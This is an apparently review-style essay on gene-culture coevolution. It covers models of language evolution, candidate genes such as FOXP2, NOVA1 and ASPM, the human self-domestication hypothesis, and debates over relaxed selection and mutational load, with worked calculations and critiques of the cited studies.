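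The best evidence for the moving-target argument is that people's ability to learn languages varies little even though the languages themselves vary widely. When Baronchelli and colleagues split their simulated population in two and let the languages change slowly, each group evolved genes suited to its own language. When the languages changed fast, they still diverged, but both groups kept mostly neutral alleles. The second outcome looks more like the real world, where Aboriginal Australian children readily learn English even though their ancestors separated from those of Europeans at least 40,000 years ago.

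Universal Grammar could have evolved earlier, when everyone spoke a simple language that hardly changed. To test this, Baronchelli and colleagues raised the chance of change from zero to 10 per cent over 2,000 generations. Genes adapted to the early language, but neutral alleles later replaced them. Genes might instead have adapted only to principles that all languages share, which by definition don't vary. Christiansen and Chater call this circular, because Universal Grammar was supposed to explain why languages share them. The argument does hold for features that are universal for some other reason, such as ease of use, but those features aren't arbitrary.

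### When biases change the language

De Boer and Thompson (2018), in *Biology-Culture Co-evolution in Finite Populations*, made the costs and benefits of a bias equal. In their model, generalists learn two types of language equally well. Specialists have a fitness of 1 + *φ* when the population speaks their preferred type and 1 − *φ* when it speaks the other. The more specialists there are, the more time the language spends in the type they prefer. If specialists make up a share *x* of the population and an all-specialist population always speaks their preferred type, that proportion of time is

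*π*(*x*) = (1 + *x*)<sup>*α*</sup> / [(1 + *x*)<sup>*α*</sup> + (1 − *x*)<sup>*α*</sup>]

When *α* is 1, specialists who make up 10 per cent of the population hear their preferred type 55 per cent of the time. With *φ* at 0.1, their average advantage is 1 per cent. When *α* is 2, they hear it about 60 per cent of the time and their advantage nearly doubles. A single specialist has almost no average advantage, so specialists have to become more common by chance before selection can have much effect.

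Chance matters more in small populations, and ancestral human groups were small. In a population of 500 whose language changes about once every ten generations, a single specialist's descendants are about a third as likely to take over as they would be if the language always suited them. By the standard formula, their chance falls from about 9 per cent to 3 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent under drift alone. In a population of 15,000 whose language changes every two generations, the probability falls about tenfold.

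These results show that fast change does not rule out genetic adaptation. But a *φ* of 0.1 is several times the selection coefficients estimated for lactase persistence, and the calculations start with the language already in the specialists' preferred state. The model also makes it harder to explain why people everywhere can learn any language. If chance helped decide which bias took over, separate groups should often have ended up with different biases.

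The universality of language learning is less of a problem if biases are very weak. In 2016 Bill Thompson, Simon Kirby and Kenny Smith modelled learners who combine an innate bias with what they hear. Smith describes the model. Each learner has many genes (100, for example), and the share that favours + sets the learner's prior probability for a + language, here called *q*. The learner chooses + if

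*q* × P(speech heard | +) > (1 − *q*) × P(speech heard | −)

where each P is the probability of hearing that speech if the language is of that type. Individuals who speak the same type of language as others have more offspring, however long they took to learn it.

If the speech a child hears fits both types equally well, a *q* of 0.51 leads to + just as surely as a *q* of 0.99. Weak biases can therefore have large effects on what people speak, and as more people speak +, the next generation hears more of it. Selection favours the bias early on, because many children hear ambiguous speech and the bias helps them choose the right type. Once nearly everyone speaks +, a child's genes hardly matter, so there is almost no selection for a stronger bias. Three sentences that are each nine times as likely in a + language favour + by 729 to 1, which is enough for even a learner with a *q* of 0.01 to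 choose +.

*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* reports that simulations ended the same way whether learners started with no preference or could at first acquire only one type of language, labelled +. At the end, almost everyone spoke + languages, but the innate bias towards them was very weak. A feature found in nearly every language is therefore poor evidence of a strong innate rule.

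This model depends on learners always choosing the likelier language. If they instead chose each language in proportion to its probability, a slight bias would have only a slight effect on the language in simple versions of the model. The model also assumes that fitness depends on speaking like one's neighbours. In the 2009 simulation, by contrast, every extra guess reduced fitness, so a strong bias and a weak one always differed in fitness. Thompson, Kirby and Smith's assumption seems more realistic, since a child who masters a pronoun rule a few months late probably loses very little. But nobody has measured how speaking differently from one's neighbours or learning more slowly affects the number of children people have.

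### FOXP2, NOVA1 and tone languages

The gene *FOXP2* once looked like direct evidence that selection had favoured speech. People with certain mutations in the gene have severe speech difficulties, and its protein differs by two amino acids between humans and chimpanzees. In 2002 Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported signs of a selective sweep at the gene and dated it to roughly the last 200,000 years. That date would have fitted the idea that modern humans had recently evolved a new capacity for speech.

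Neanderthals had the same two changes, so the changes are probably much older than the proposed sweep. *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations* (Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues, 2018) then examined hundreds of genomes from around the world and found no sign of a recent sweep. The original signal seems to have come from the mix of people in the sample. Selection could still have favoured the changes long ago, since the traces of a sweep fade. But the review *FOXP2* reports that one of the changes also arose in some carnivores and bats, and that whales, which learn their calls, have neither. The changes may affect the voice or brain, but they are clearly not enough to produce language, and not every species needs them for vocal learning.

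*NOVA1* is a more recent candidate. Its protein helps nerve cells edit RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions. Tajima, Vargas and colleagues studied a change of one amino acid that Neanderthals and their relatives the Denisovans lacked (*A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, 2025). All but six of 650,058 human sequences in a database have the change. The samples are anonymous, so the researchers couldn't find out whether the six exceptions came from people with unusual speech.

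Tajima and colleagues gave mice the human version of *NOVA1*. The mice developed normally and the protein attached to RNA much as before, but the cells edited some RNA differently and the mice made different calls, both as pups and as adults. The researchers estimate an *s* of 0.082 per cent, with a 1.9 per cent probability of a result this strong without selection. Another test gave 4.6 per cent, which they consider only suggestive because they had tried several tests. By the log-odds formula, an allele with this advantage takes more than 300,000 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent. If the estimate is right, the benefit must have lasted through many changes of vocabulary and grammar. It need not have involved speech, because *NOVA1* also affects movement and other brain functions, and mouse calls are very different from human language.

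In a 2007 study, Dan Dediu and Robert Ladd looked for the opposite effect, of genes on languages. In tone languages such as Cantonese, pitch can change the meaning of a word. They found that these languages were less common in populations where recent variants of two brain-development genes, *ASPM* and *Microcephalin*, were common. The proposed cause, according to *Real-Time Correlates of Phonological Quantity Reveal Unity of Tonal and Non-Tonal Languages*, was a very small bias in how people learn or process pitch, which could affect a language over many generations.

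Populations with shared ancestors tend to have similar genes and similar languages, so a correlation of this kind can easily mislead. *Tone and genes*, a retest with more languages and newer methods, supports a weak effect of *ASPM* but not of *Microcephalin*. *The Derived Allele of ASPM Is Associated with Lexical Tone Perception* and *ASPM-lexical tone association in speakers of a tone language* also report links between *ASPM* and how individuals process tone. The first of these two papers notes that earlier studies had found no link between the two genes' variants and brain size or general mental ability. If the *ASPM* effect is real, it is an example of genes influencing culture (step 4 of the loop) through a weak bias that culture amplifies. It doesn't show that speaking a language without tones favoured the variant.

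### What stayed the same for long enough

Genes could have adapted to demands that every language makes. All spoken languages require people to control their breath, tongue and lips, to hear small differences between sounds and to copy new ones. People must also remember thousands of words and work out what a speaker means. These demands persist even when every word changes. Christiansen and Chater accept that selection could have favoured such abilities, and object only to arbitrary innate rules.

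Christiansen and colleagues simulated features that improve communication, while keeping a comparable amount of random change in what people learned. The relevant alleles took over within 33 to 269 generations, even when everyone started with neutral ones. Smith describes a model by Bart de Boer in which vowels evolve culturally to be easier to tell apart, spreading out until they reach the limits of what people's mouths can produce and their ears can distinguish. Selection then favours people who can produce a wider range of vowels or hear finer differences, and the vowels spread out further. The particular vowels can change while selection continues in the same direction.

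Memory could have evolved in a similar way. *Modeling Coevolution between Language and Memory Capacity during Language Origin* reports simulations supporting the idea that language and memory capacity evolved together. Vocal learning has also evolved in other animals, and *Evolution of speech-specific cognitive adaptations* argues from such cases that vocal mimicry can evolve relatively quickly. But an ability that people use for language need not have evolved for it. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* gives the example of chess, which relies on many mental abilities that nobody supposes evolved for that purpose. Better memory would also have helped people make tools or find food.

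Selection can favour ways of coping with change. Young indigo buntings, which migrate by the stars, learn which part of the sky the stars rotate around. They don't inherit a map of the sky, because the positions of the stars shift over evolutionary time. When an experimenter made a planetarium's sky rotate around Betelgeuse, the birds treated that direction as north. Children may likewise inherit ways of finding patterns in speech without inheriting the patterns.

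In the moving-target simulations, fast cultural change still exerted selection on genes, favouring neutral alleles that let people learn whatever language they encountered. Individual words and rules may therefore have changed too quickly for genes to adapt to them, while the constant change favoured people who were good at learning new ones. Selection would then have acted on a trait that shapes culture, but researchers have not yet identified alleles that spread for this reason.

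## Whether humans domesticated themselves

Temperament affects culture too, since people have few chances to learn from neighbours who are likely to attack them. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, natural selection made humans tamer, much as dogs became tamer than wolves, and some features of the human face, skull and childhood are side effects. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* credits the anthropologist Franz Boas with first calling humans "self-domesticated". Other scientists often dismissed the idea because it lacked a mechanism and seemed untestable. The name is slightly misleading because, as *Evolution and dysfunction of human cognitive and social traits* points out, nobody was deliberately breeding tamer people.

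Current versions of the self-domestication hypothesis concern reactive aggression, impulsive violence in response to a threat or provocation. Proactive aggression is premeditated, as in an ambush. The two depend on different brain mechanisms, so selection could reduce one without reducing the other. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham (2019) reports in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* that aggressive conflict within groups is 100 to 1,000 times less frequent in humans than in wild chimpanzees and bonobos.

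### Friendliness or execution

Brian Hare (2017), in *Survival of the Friendliest*, argues that selection favoured people who were friendly towards strangers from their own group. In *The Friendliest Human*, Hare adds that this friendliness let people build larger social networks, which sped up innovation, but that people lose it when they think their group is under threat. If Hare is right, a change in temperament made culture accumulate faster, which would be step 4 of the loop.

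Wrangham agrees that humans became less aggressive but doubts that the benefits of cooperation could have started the process, because friendliness is an advantage only if something restrains aggressive males. In most primates that live in groups with several males, the best fighter dominates the others and fathers the most young. If early humans had refused to hunt with a violent man, he could have taken their food. Women may have preferred gentler men, but aggressive male chimpanzees and baboons routinely force females to mate.

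Wrangham argues that language let men who were too weak to beat a bully in a fight agree to kill him together and choose a moment when he could not fight back. Chimpanzees sometimes kill in groups, but they can't tell one another whom they want to kill or arrange to do it later. Anthropologists have recorded capital punishment among mobile foragers on every continent where such peoples live, and aggressive bullies are common victims. Because the killings are planned, they select against reactive aggression but not proactive aggression.

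In this version, the selection comes from a social practice. Henrich makes a similar argument about punishment in general, in which communities punish rule-breakers with increasing severity, up to execution. Other researchers think weapons gave weaker men the advantage. Wrangham objects that people had throwing spears by at least 400,000 years ago and that Neanderthals had weapons too, but only *Homo sapiens* shows signs of domestication. However, Wrangham's own explanation requires *Homo sapiens* to have had much better language than Neanderthals, a claim that researchers dispute.

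Wrangham also calls for calculations of how many executions the hypothesis requires. The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate. Suppose 1 per cent of men in each generation are executed, these men are one standard deviation more aggressive than average, and they die with half the children they would otherwise have had. Fathers are then about 0.005 standard deviations less aggressive than men in general. If mothers are unaffected, the selection differential is half that. With a heritability of 0.5, average aggressiveness falls by one standard deviation in about 800 generations, or 22,000 years. Even rare executions could therefore have had a large effect over 300,000 years.

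Selection this weak is also easy to cancel. If, executions aside, men one standard deviation more aggressive than average had just half a per cent more children, average aggressiveness would not change. Foragers' executions of bullies would therefore have lowered it only if the bullies who survived did not have enough extra children to make up the difference, and nobody has data on that for the distant past.

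### Embryonic cells and farm foxes

Temperament leaves no fossils, so the hypothesis relies on a supposed link between tameness and anatomy. Domesticated mammals often have white patches, floppy ears, shorter muzzles and smaller brains than their wild relatives, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014), in *The “Domestication Syndrome” in Mammals*, proposed that neural-crest cells connect these traits. These cells form along the back of the early embryo, then migrate through the body and give rise to pigment cells, much of the skull, the precursors of teeth and the inner part of the adrenal glands, which help produce the body's response to fear and stress.

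Breeders who choose the calmest animals tend to choose ones with smaller, less active adrenal glands. Wilkins and colleagues suggest that these animals carry alleles that slightly reduce the number of neural-crest cells reaching their destinations. As those alleles become more common, fewer of the cells reach the skin, jaws and teeth as well. White patches often appear on the paws and the tip of the tail, which are among the places furthest from where the cells start. Dozens of genes probably contribute, each with a modest effect, because disabling a single important neural-crest gene is often fatal. A smaller face in humans could be a similar side effect.

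The best-known evidence that selection for tameness produces the syndrome comes from a fox experiment that Dmitry Belyaev began in Novosibirsk in 1959. Researchers bred only the tamest foxes in each generation. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that within six generations some foxes had white spots, floppy ears and curly tails, none of which the researchers had selected for.

In 2020, Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this account. Wilkins and colleagues had described the first foxes as effectively wild, but the foxes' ancestors came from fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Some foxes on those farms were tame or spotted decades before Belyaev started his experiment. The experiment may therefore have made existing traits more common, and chance could have contributed, since the breeding population was small. Experiments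 with rats avoid part of this objection because they began with wild-caught animals. Selection for tameness changed the rats' behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry, and some developed white patches, but these changes are much less than the full syndrome.

Lord and colleagues also doubted that domesticated animals share a single syndrome. Wilkins and colleagues' data give this doubt some support. They list docility in all domesticated species, but smaller teeth only in mice, dogs and pigs, and curly tails only in dogs, foxes and pigs. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, reject neural-crest cells as a unified explanation. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* instead attributes the shared traits to changes in how animals reproduce when people keep them.

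Wrangham replies that selection for tameness is the only selective pressure known to produce the syndrome. That reply works only if the syndrome exists, and reproductive disruption is now a rival explanation. *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial*, a 2025 defence of human self-domestication, concedes that not all domesticated species have the full set of traits and that experts disagree about neural-crest cells. It still treats the resemblance between humans and domesticated species as informative, citing long childhoods and adult play as well as faces. If there is no common syndrome, humans could still have become less aggressive, but a smaller face would be weak evidence of it.

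Biologists disagree about what domestication means. Lord and colleagues have since proposed calling a population domesticated if it sustains itself and lives only in human-made surroundings. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects that this definition includes bed bugs, excludes racehorses, and would allow a population to become domesticated without evolving. The hypothesis that humans domesticated themselves requires Kohl's evolutionary definition, because it concerns inherited temperament, not where people live.

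### Smaller faces

The oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old. They already have shorter faces, smaller teeth and weaker brow ridges than earlier humans, which is why Wrangham thinks self-domestication began before 300,000 years ago.

In *Craniofacial Feminization, Social Tolerance, and the Origins of Behavioral Modernity* (2014), Cieri, Churchill and colleagues looked for later changes by comparing 13 modern human skulls more than 80,000 years old, 41 from between 38,000 and 10,000 years ago, and 1,367 from the twentieth century. Over time, brow ridges became smaller and upper faces shorter. The researchers attribute this to weaker effects of testosterone and argue that people had become more tolerant of one another, which would have allowed them to live closer together and exchange ideas. In Duke Today's *Society Bloomed With Gentler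 Personalities and More Feminine Faces* (2014), they connect the change to the spread of art and advanced tools about 50,000 years ago.

The bones cannot show whether people had less testosterone or fewer receptors for it, and 13 skulls are a very small sample of everyone who lived before 80,000 years ago. Behaviour is even harder to infer. Live Science's *Why You Don't Look Like a Caveman* quotes the researcher Bribiescas, who warns that diet and activity also affect testosterone. Food could also have changed faces more directly. Hull York Medical School's *Need for social skills helped shape modern human face* links 100,000 years of shrinking faces to cooking and food processing, and lists breathing and climate as other influences. It also suggests that smoother foreheads helped people communicate with their eyebrows, which would mean that selection acted on social life but not against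 aggression.

Much of the change may not have required directional selection. In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, Hubbe and Harvati (2026) compared six models of evolution with measurements of 87 fossil skulls from the past two million years. According to the University of Tübingen's *Larger Brain, Smaller Face* (2026), random change and long periods of stability explained the differences much better than steady selection for smaller faces. Hubbe suggests that culture allowed the skull to vary because people depended less on a particular anatomy. However, Harvati thinks the especially small faces of modern humans may be linked to profound changes in behaviour.

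The 2025 study *Accelerated evolution increased craniofacial divergence between humans and great apes* found that human skulls and faces had changed about twice as much as a constant rate of neutral evolution would predict, and presented this as a sign of selection. The two results may be compatible, because the 2025 study compared living humans with other apes and its total therefore includes changes from before the genus *Homo* existed. Neither study can distinguish selection on temperament from selection on chewing.

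Violence could have become less useful even without executions. Cieri and colleagues suggested that tolerance became more advantageous as populations grew denser. Wrangham objected that this didn't explain what held back dominant males, and that genetic data imply a shrinking population between 200,000 and about 50,000 years ago. *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* answered the first objection in 2025. Among modern hunter-gatherers, population density strongly affects mating systems and how men compete with one another, so a change in density could have altered selection on fighting ability, though this doesn't answer the objection that the population was shrinking.

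### The BAZ1B experiments

Genetic evidence might link faces to behaviour more directly than bones can. People with Williams-Beuren syndrome lack one copy of a stretch of DNA containing 28 genes. They tend to be unusually friendly and to have distinctive, smaller faces. People with an extra copy of the same stretch tend to differ in the opposite directions. One of the 28 genes, *BAZ1B*, affects neural-crest cells.

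Zanella, Vitriolo and colleagues (2019), in *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region*, made neural-crest stem cells from four people with the syndrome, three with the extra copy and four with neither. They also used cells from a patient whose missing stretch did not include *BAZ1B*. When they reduced the gene's activity by about 40 or 70 per cent, the activity of 448 other genes rose or fell with it, and neural-crest cells took longer to form. The reduction did not consistently slow migration. Cells with the extra DNA moved more slowly, but cells from a person with Williams-Beuren syndrome moved faster.

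The researchers then looked for DNA changes that nearly all living people have but Neanderthals and Denisovans lacked. Genes that respond to *BAZ1B* overlapped most strongly with genes with unusually many of these changes in the DNA that controls their activity. Zanella and colleagues call this the first empirical validation of human self-domestication. That claim is too strong, because their experiments did not test aggression and selection for a smaller jaw could have changed the same genes. The experiments are good evidence that *BAZ1B* influences the cells that build the face.

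The genetic parallel with domesticated animals is weaker than the parallel with facial development. Earlier work had reported that genes with signs of selection in modern humans overlap with those selected in dogs, cats, cattle and horses. But when Zanella and colleagues compared gene lists with the 30 genes *BAZ1B* controls most directly, only the list of human regulatory changes overlapped significantly. Variants of *GTF2I*, another gene in the same stretch of DNA, and of related genes do appear to make dogs and foxes unusually sociable. Wrangham and Fitch both helped propose the neural-crest mechanism. But according to a Chinese-language news report by Alan Chiu, Wrangham warned against making too much of *BAZ1B*, and Fitch was sceptical about the similarity between human self-domestication and animal domestication.

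### Less anger or more control

People may rarely attack others because they seldom feel the impulse or because they restrain it. Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, argue that selection favoured the ability to control emotions in response to other people and to express them differently in different settings. In their view, human social evolution resembles that of other social mammals more than it resembles domestication.

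Wrangham considers self-control an insufficient cause, because a dominant male with excellent self-control would still gain by attacking rivals who threatened his position. But self-control could still be the trait that selection favoured. If a group kills men who lose their temper, men who can restrain themselves survive as well as men who never get angry. Execution could have been the cause even if Shilton and colleagues are right that self-control is what evolved. In that case there would be less reason to expect the side effects of domestication, and the shape of the face would be poor evidence either way.

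The distinction also matters for culture. People who had simply become calmer would tolerate more neighbours, but people with better control could also adjust to local rules about when to be angry. These rules differ between societies and can change quickly. Such control would remain useful when the rules changed, just as a general ability to learn languages remains useful when a language changes.

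### Evidence that could settle it

Selection against violent temperaments would be selection on motivation, one of the traits that steer culture. Unlike selection for milk digestion or malaria resistance, it would contradict the claim that genes changed but those traits did not. Humans plausibly evolved to be less reactively aggressive than their ancestors, but this is unproven, and no one has identified an allele that spread because it reduced such aggression.

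The most useful genetic evidence would be alleles that reduce reactive aggression and that became common in *Homo sapiens* at about the right time, and whose spread could not be explained by their effects on the face, diet or immunity. Such alleles are hard to find. If everyone now has them, researchers can't compare carriers with non-carriers, so they have to put the older versions into cells or animals, as they did with *NOVA1*. Alleles that only some people carry are easier to study. Comparing siblings could show whether they affect aggression, and ancient DNA could show when they spread. But any recent changes would reveal little about a process that supposedly began 300,000 years ago. The same is true of shifts in behavioural polygenic scores since farming began, and of the differences in domestication-related genes that *Recent selection of candidate genes for mammal domestication in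 Europeans* reports between Bronze Age and modern Europeans.

Dates could rule out some versions sooner. Wrangham's version fails if language good enough for planning executions appeared only after faces had shrunk, or if Neanderthals had it too. The version that links tolerance to the technology of 50,000 years ago cannot explain the much older short faces at Jebel Irhoud, although tolerance could have increased more than once.

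Even good dates would leave the role of culture uncertain, because there is no human group to use as a comparison. Dairying peoples had neighbours who did not drink milk, whereas Wrangham proposes that the ancestors of all living people executed bullies. Some researchers have therefore turned to other species, usually bonobos, though *Elephants as an animal model for self-domestication* proposes that elephants also domesticated themselves. In Wrangham's account, female bonobos formed coalitions against aggressive males, and the males evolved to be less aggressive, all without language. Proof that humans also evolved to be tamer would therefore not show that a cultural practice was the cause.

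## When culture removes the selection pressure

If early humans executed violent men, they created a selection pressure, but many other cultural practices weaken existing ones. A fur coat keeps people warm whatever alleles they carry, so alleles that help the body withstand cold make less difference to survival. Similarly, cooking reduces the advantage of strong jaws, and medicine reduces the advantage of resistance to many diseases. The claim that culture freed humans from natural selection is based on this relaxed selection.

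### How harmful alleles build up

Mutation keeps producing harmful alleles, and selection keeps removing them. Suppose two copies of such an allele reduce fitness by *s* and one copy reduces it by *hs*, where *h* runs from 0 (one copy does nothing) to 1 (one copy has the full effect). While the allele is rare, nearly everyone who has it has a single copy, so selection removes a share *hs* of the copies each generation. Mutation adds new copies at a rate *u*. The two balance when the allele's frequency is about

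*q* ≈ *u* / (*hs*)

The formula holds for dominant and partly dominant alleles. If one copy is harmless, the frequency is instead about the square root of *u*/*s*.

If a gene mutates to a harmful version once in 100,000 copies, with *s* at 2 per cent and *h* at 0.5, the harmful allele's frequency is 0.1 per cent and about one person in 500 carries it. If a treatment halves *s*, the frequency eventually doubles and one person in 250 is a carrier. But the remaining gap to the new frequency closes by only half a per cent per generation, so the allele takes about 140 generations, or 3,900 years, to get halfway there. After ten generations it is only about 5 per cent more common than before.

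Severe diseases become more common much faster when treatment weakens selection. If a dominant allele kills all its carriers before they have children, every case is a new mutation. A treatment that halves *s* also eventually doubles this allele's frequency, but half of the increase comes in the first generation. Medicine can therefore quickly make some very rare diseases more common, while mildly harmful alleles take thousands of years to build up.

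Medicine can also strengthen selection. In *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism*, the geneticist Michael Lynch (2016) considers an allele that reduces its carriers' fitness by 1 per cent. If screening stopped parents from passing on a fifth of the copies, the allele would eventually become 21 times rarer, with half of that decline happening in about the first three generations.

Genetic change can be slow because generations are long, even when culture isn't shielding genes from selection. Marriott and Chebib (2016), in *Divergent Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, simulated agents that gathered food, bred and, in some runs, learned from one another. Genes for breeding and learning spread more slowly among the social learners, but their generations also lasted about twice as long. Per generation, the social learners' genes changed slightly faster than those of agents that could not learn.

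### Whether culture keeps people adapted

Some evolutionary psychologists argue that human minds are still adapted to the world of Pleistocene foragers, because technology has changed the environment faster than genes could evolve. Laland and Brown (2006) reply in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis* that people mostly build surroundings that suit the bodies and minds they already have. An air-conditioned flat looks nothing like the savannah, but it stays at a temperature that human bodies tolerate well.

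Laland and Brown distinguish two responses to a new problem caused by a cultural practice. People may find a cultural solution. For example, crowded towns exposed their inhabitants to measles, smallpox and typhoid, and people eventually built sewers and purified their water. If such a solution works well enough, the problem does not change allele frequencies. If people find no solution, selection on genes follows, as it did when West African farmers cleared land and thereby spread malaria. Laland and Brown expect the cultural response to be much more common because it is faster.

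Culture can prevent genetic change only if people find a solution before many generations have lived with the problem. Ancient DNA shows strong selection on immune genes in the Bronze Age, thousands of years before anyone had vaccines or understood infection.

Culture can also relax a selection pressure that it created. Laland and Brown suggest that reading and other close work in childhood led to short sight in people with alleles that had made little difference to foragers, and that glasses then weakened the selection against those alleles.

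Laland and Brown cite population growth as evidence that people remain well adapted. Human numbers grew rapidly after the Pleistocene among farming and industrial peoples but not among foragers, which would be odd if the new conditions suited people badly. This is good evidence against a general mismatch that lowers survival, but weaker evidence about inherited traits, because vaccines and fertiliser could make even a poorly adapted population grow. Birth rates have also fallen below replacement in many rich countries. Laland and Brown accept that some mismatches persist, such as a taste for salt, fat and sugar that now makes people ill.

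### A transition from genes to culture

In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* (2025), Waring and Wood go further than in their 2021 review and argue that culture is replacing genes as the main way humans inherit adaptations. They compare this to the earlier change from RNA to DNA as the molecule that stores hereditary information.

Their argument starts from the breeder's equation, divided by the generation time *G*:

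Δ*Z* = *h*²*S* / *G*

Here Δ*Z* is the change in a trait per unit of time, and *h*² is heritability, not the square of the dominance measure above. If heritability and selection were equal in both systems, a practice that people passed on once a year would change 28 times as fast as a trait that parents passed on every 28 years. Waring and Wood add that *h*² can be high in culture because teachers correct mistakes, and *S* can be high because learners choose whom to copy. But they also note that learning from many people at once tends to reduce *S*. They don't measure either quantity, so the equation shows that culture could change faster but not by how much.

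Waring and Wood divide the transition into three stages. In the first, genes limit how much culture a species can have. In the second, genes and culture reinforce each other, as in the usual account of dairying and lactase persistence. In the third, people solve problems culturally before selection can act, which Waring and Wood call pre-emption. They estimate that humans have recently entered this third stage and are still far from completing the transition.

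Most of their examples of pre-emption come from modern medicine. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died, and a daughter born by caesarean is more likely to need one herself. Lactase pills help some people without the persistence allele digest lactose. But showing that pre-emption has become the usual outcome would require a count of the problems that culture solved and those that still led to genetic change, not just a list of examples.

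Waring and Wood propose two measurements to track the transition. The first is culture's share of the variation that culture and genes together explain in a trait:

*T*<sub>P</sub> = *η*<sub>C</sub>² / (*η*<sub>C</sub>² + *η*<sub>G</sub>²)

If culture explains 30 per cent of the variation and genes explain 20 per cent, *T*<sub>P</sub> is 0.6. The second measure, *T*<sub>ω</sub>, is the share of variation in fitness that lies between groups rather than within them. Both should approach 1 as the transition nears completion.

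*T*<sub>P</sub> can mislead because it measures differences between people, not how much they depend on culture. If a country gives every child the same good food and schooling, culture explains less of the remaining variation and genes explain more. *T*<sub>P</sub> then falls, although everyone relies on culture as much as ever. *T*<sub>ω</sub> can mislead too. According to the University of Maine, Waring asks whether a person's genes or country matters more for how their life turns out. The country may well matter more for health and income, but fitness depends on surviving children, and people in countries with the best hospitals often have fewer surviving children.

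Waring and Wood report no values for either measurement over time, and they concede that genotype still plays "an overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits". Their main genetic prediction is that alleles that medicine has made less harmful will accumulate. They also expect groups to gain more control over reproduction and child-rearing. According to the University of Maine, the team is still developing mathematical models and planning to collect long-term data. So far, the transition is more a way of organising known cases than a tested theory.

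### Predictions of genetic decline

Geneticists worried about the accumulation of harmful alleles long before anyone proposed such a transition. In 1950 Hermann Muller compared harmful mutations to a company's lorries. A company that buys two lorries a year and keeps each for three years has a fleet of six, and if the lorries last longer, the fleet grows. Similarly, medicine lets harmful mutations last longer, so more of them build up in the population. Muller thought medicine's benefit would be temporary, because mutations would accumulate until they caused as many deaths and childless lives as before. He argued that the only humane alternative was deliberate control over who reproduced.

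In *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics*, Maxwell reconstructs Muller's estimate that harmful mutations prevented a fifth of potential births, so that couples with 2.3 children had conceived about three. If the number of mutations doubled, two fifths of potential births would be lost and couples would have only 1.8 children, too few to replace themselves. This reasoning is flawed because, as the geneticist Bruce Wallace later pointed out, people with access to birth control decide roughly how many children they want, so a couple who lose a pregnancy can try again.

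Muller's theory also lost ground when researchers found far more common genetic variants in people and fruit flies than it could explain as rare harmful mutations, according to *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*. But the concern about relaxed selection survived, and Lynch revived it in 2016 with a simple calculation. A newborn has about 100 new mutations. If 1 per cent of them are harmful and each of those reduces fitness by 1 per cent, the expected loss is

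100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01

or 1 per cent per generation. Lynch thinks the figure could be as high as 5 per cent, and warns that the brain may be especially vulnerable because thousands of genes affect it. The calculation assumes that selection against mildly harmful mutations has stopped completely, which Lynch expects only in the most technologically advanced societies.

As a check, Lynch used an experiment on mice with faulty DNA repair, whose litters shrank by 3.35 per cent per generation. Their mutation rate was about 6.7 times the human rate, which suggests a human decline of 0.5 per cent per generation. Maxwell objects that the experiment tested a higher mutation rate rather than relaxed selection. This objection is only partly fair, because the researchers bred brothers with sisters to make selection less effective.

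A better experiment has since given a lower figure. Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024), in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*, bred 55 lines of ordinary laboratory mice for 21 generations, again mating brothers with sisters. They froze embryos from near the start and later thawed them for comparison. Litter size in the experimental lines rose by 13.5 per cent over the experiment, presumably because conditions improved, and only the comparison with the thawed mice showed that litters were 3.6 per cent smaller than they would otherwise have been. That is a loss of about 0.2 per cent per generation, though the estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no loss.

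People have nearly twice as many mutations per generation, so Chebib and colleagues put the human equivalent at about 0.38 per cent. The table compares the estimates over eight generations, or about 200 years.

| Basis of estimate | Loss per generation | Loss after eight generations |
|---|---|---|
| Lynch, higher calculation | 5% | 34% |
| Lynch, main calculation | 1% | 8% |
| Lynch, mice with faulty DNA repair | 0.5% | 4% |
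| Chebib and colleagues, ordinary mice | 0.38% | 3% |

Even 3 per cent is probably too high. Inbreeding gives mice two copies of many harmful alleles, whereas a person nearly always has only one copy of a new mutation, which may halve the damage. Selection also still removes the most harmful mutations, many of them before birth. *Accounting for the genetic load in assisted reproductive technology* (Van Oosterhout, Marcu and Immler, 2022) says that harmful mutations might contribute to the death of up to nearly 90 per cent of fertilised eggs.

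Useful mutations may offset some of the harm too. In *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025) simulated populations in which each newborn had between two and ten new harmful mutations. In one run, nearly nine times as many harmful mutations as useful ones spread to the whole population, but the useful ones had effects about 100 times as large, so average fitness rose. Raising the mutation rate by 10 per cent, roughly the effect of the recent increase in fathers' ages, sped up adaptation. But the simulation didn't relax selection. Medicine that reduces the harm of bad mutations could also reduce the benefit of the good ones that compensate for them.

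Maxwell's main objection concerns what "decline" means. Type 1 diabetes used to kill children, but with insulin many people who have it live to have families. Alleles that raise the risk of the disease may therefore become more common without anyone having fewer children. Lynch's 1 per cent is a loss of fitness under the old conditions, without treatment, and doesn't mean a 1 per cent loss of strength or intelligence. James Crow, who shared some of Muller's concern, suggested that nobody worries about having to wear spectacles for short sight.

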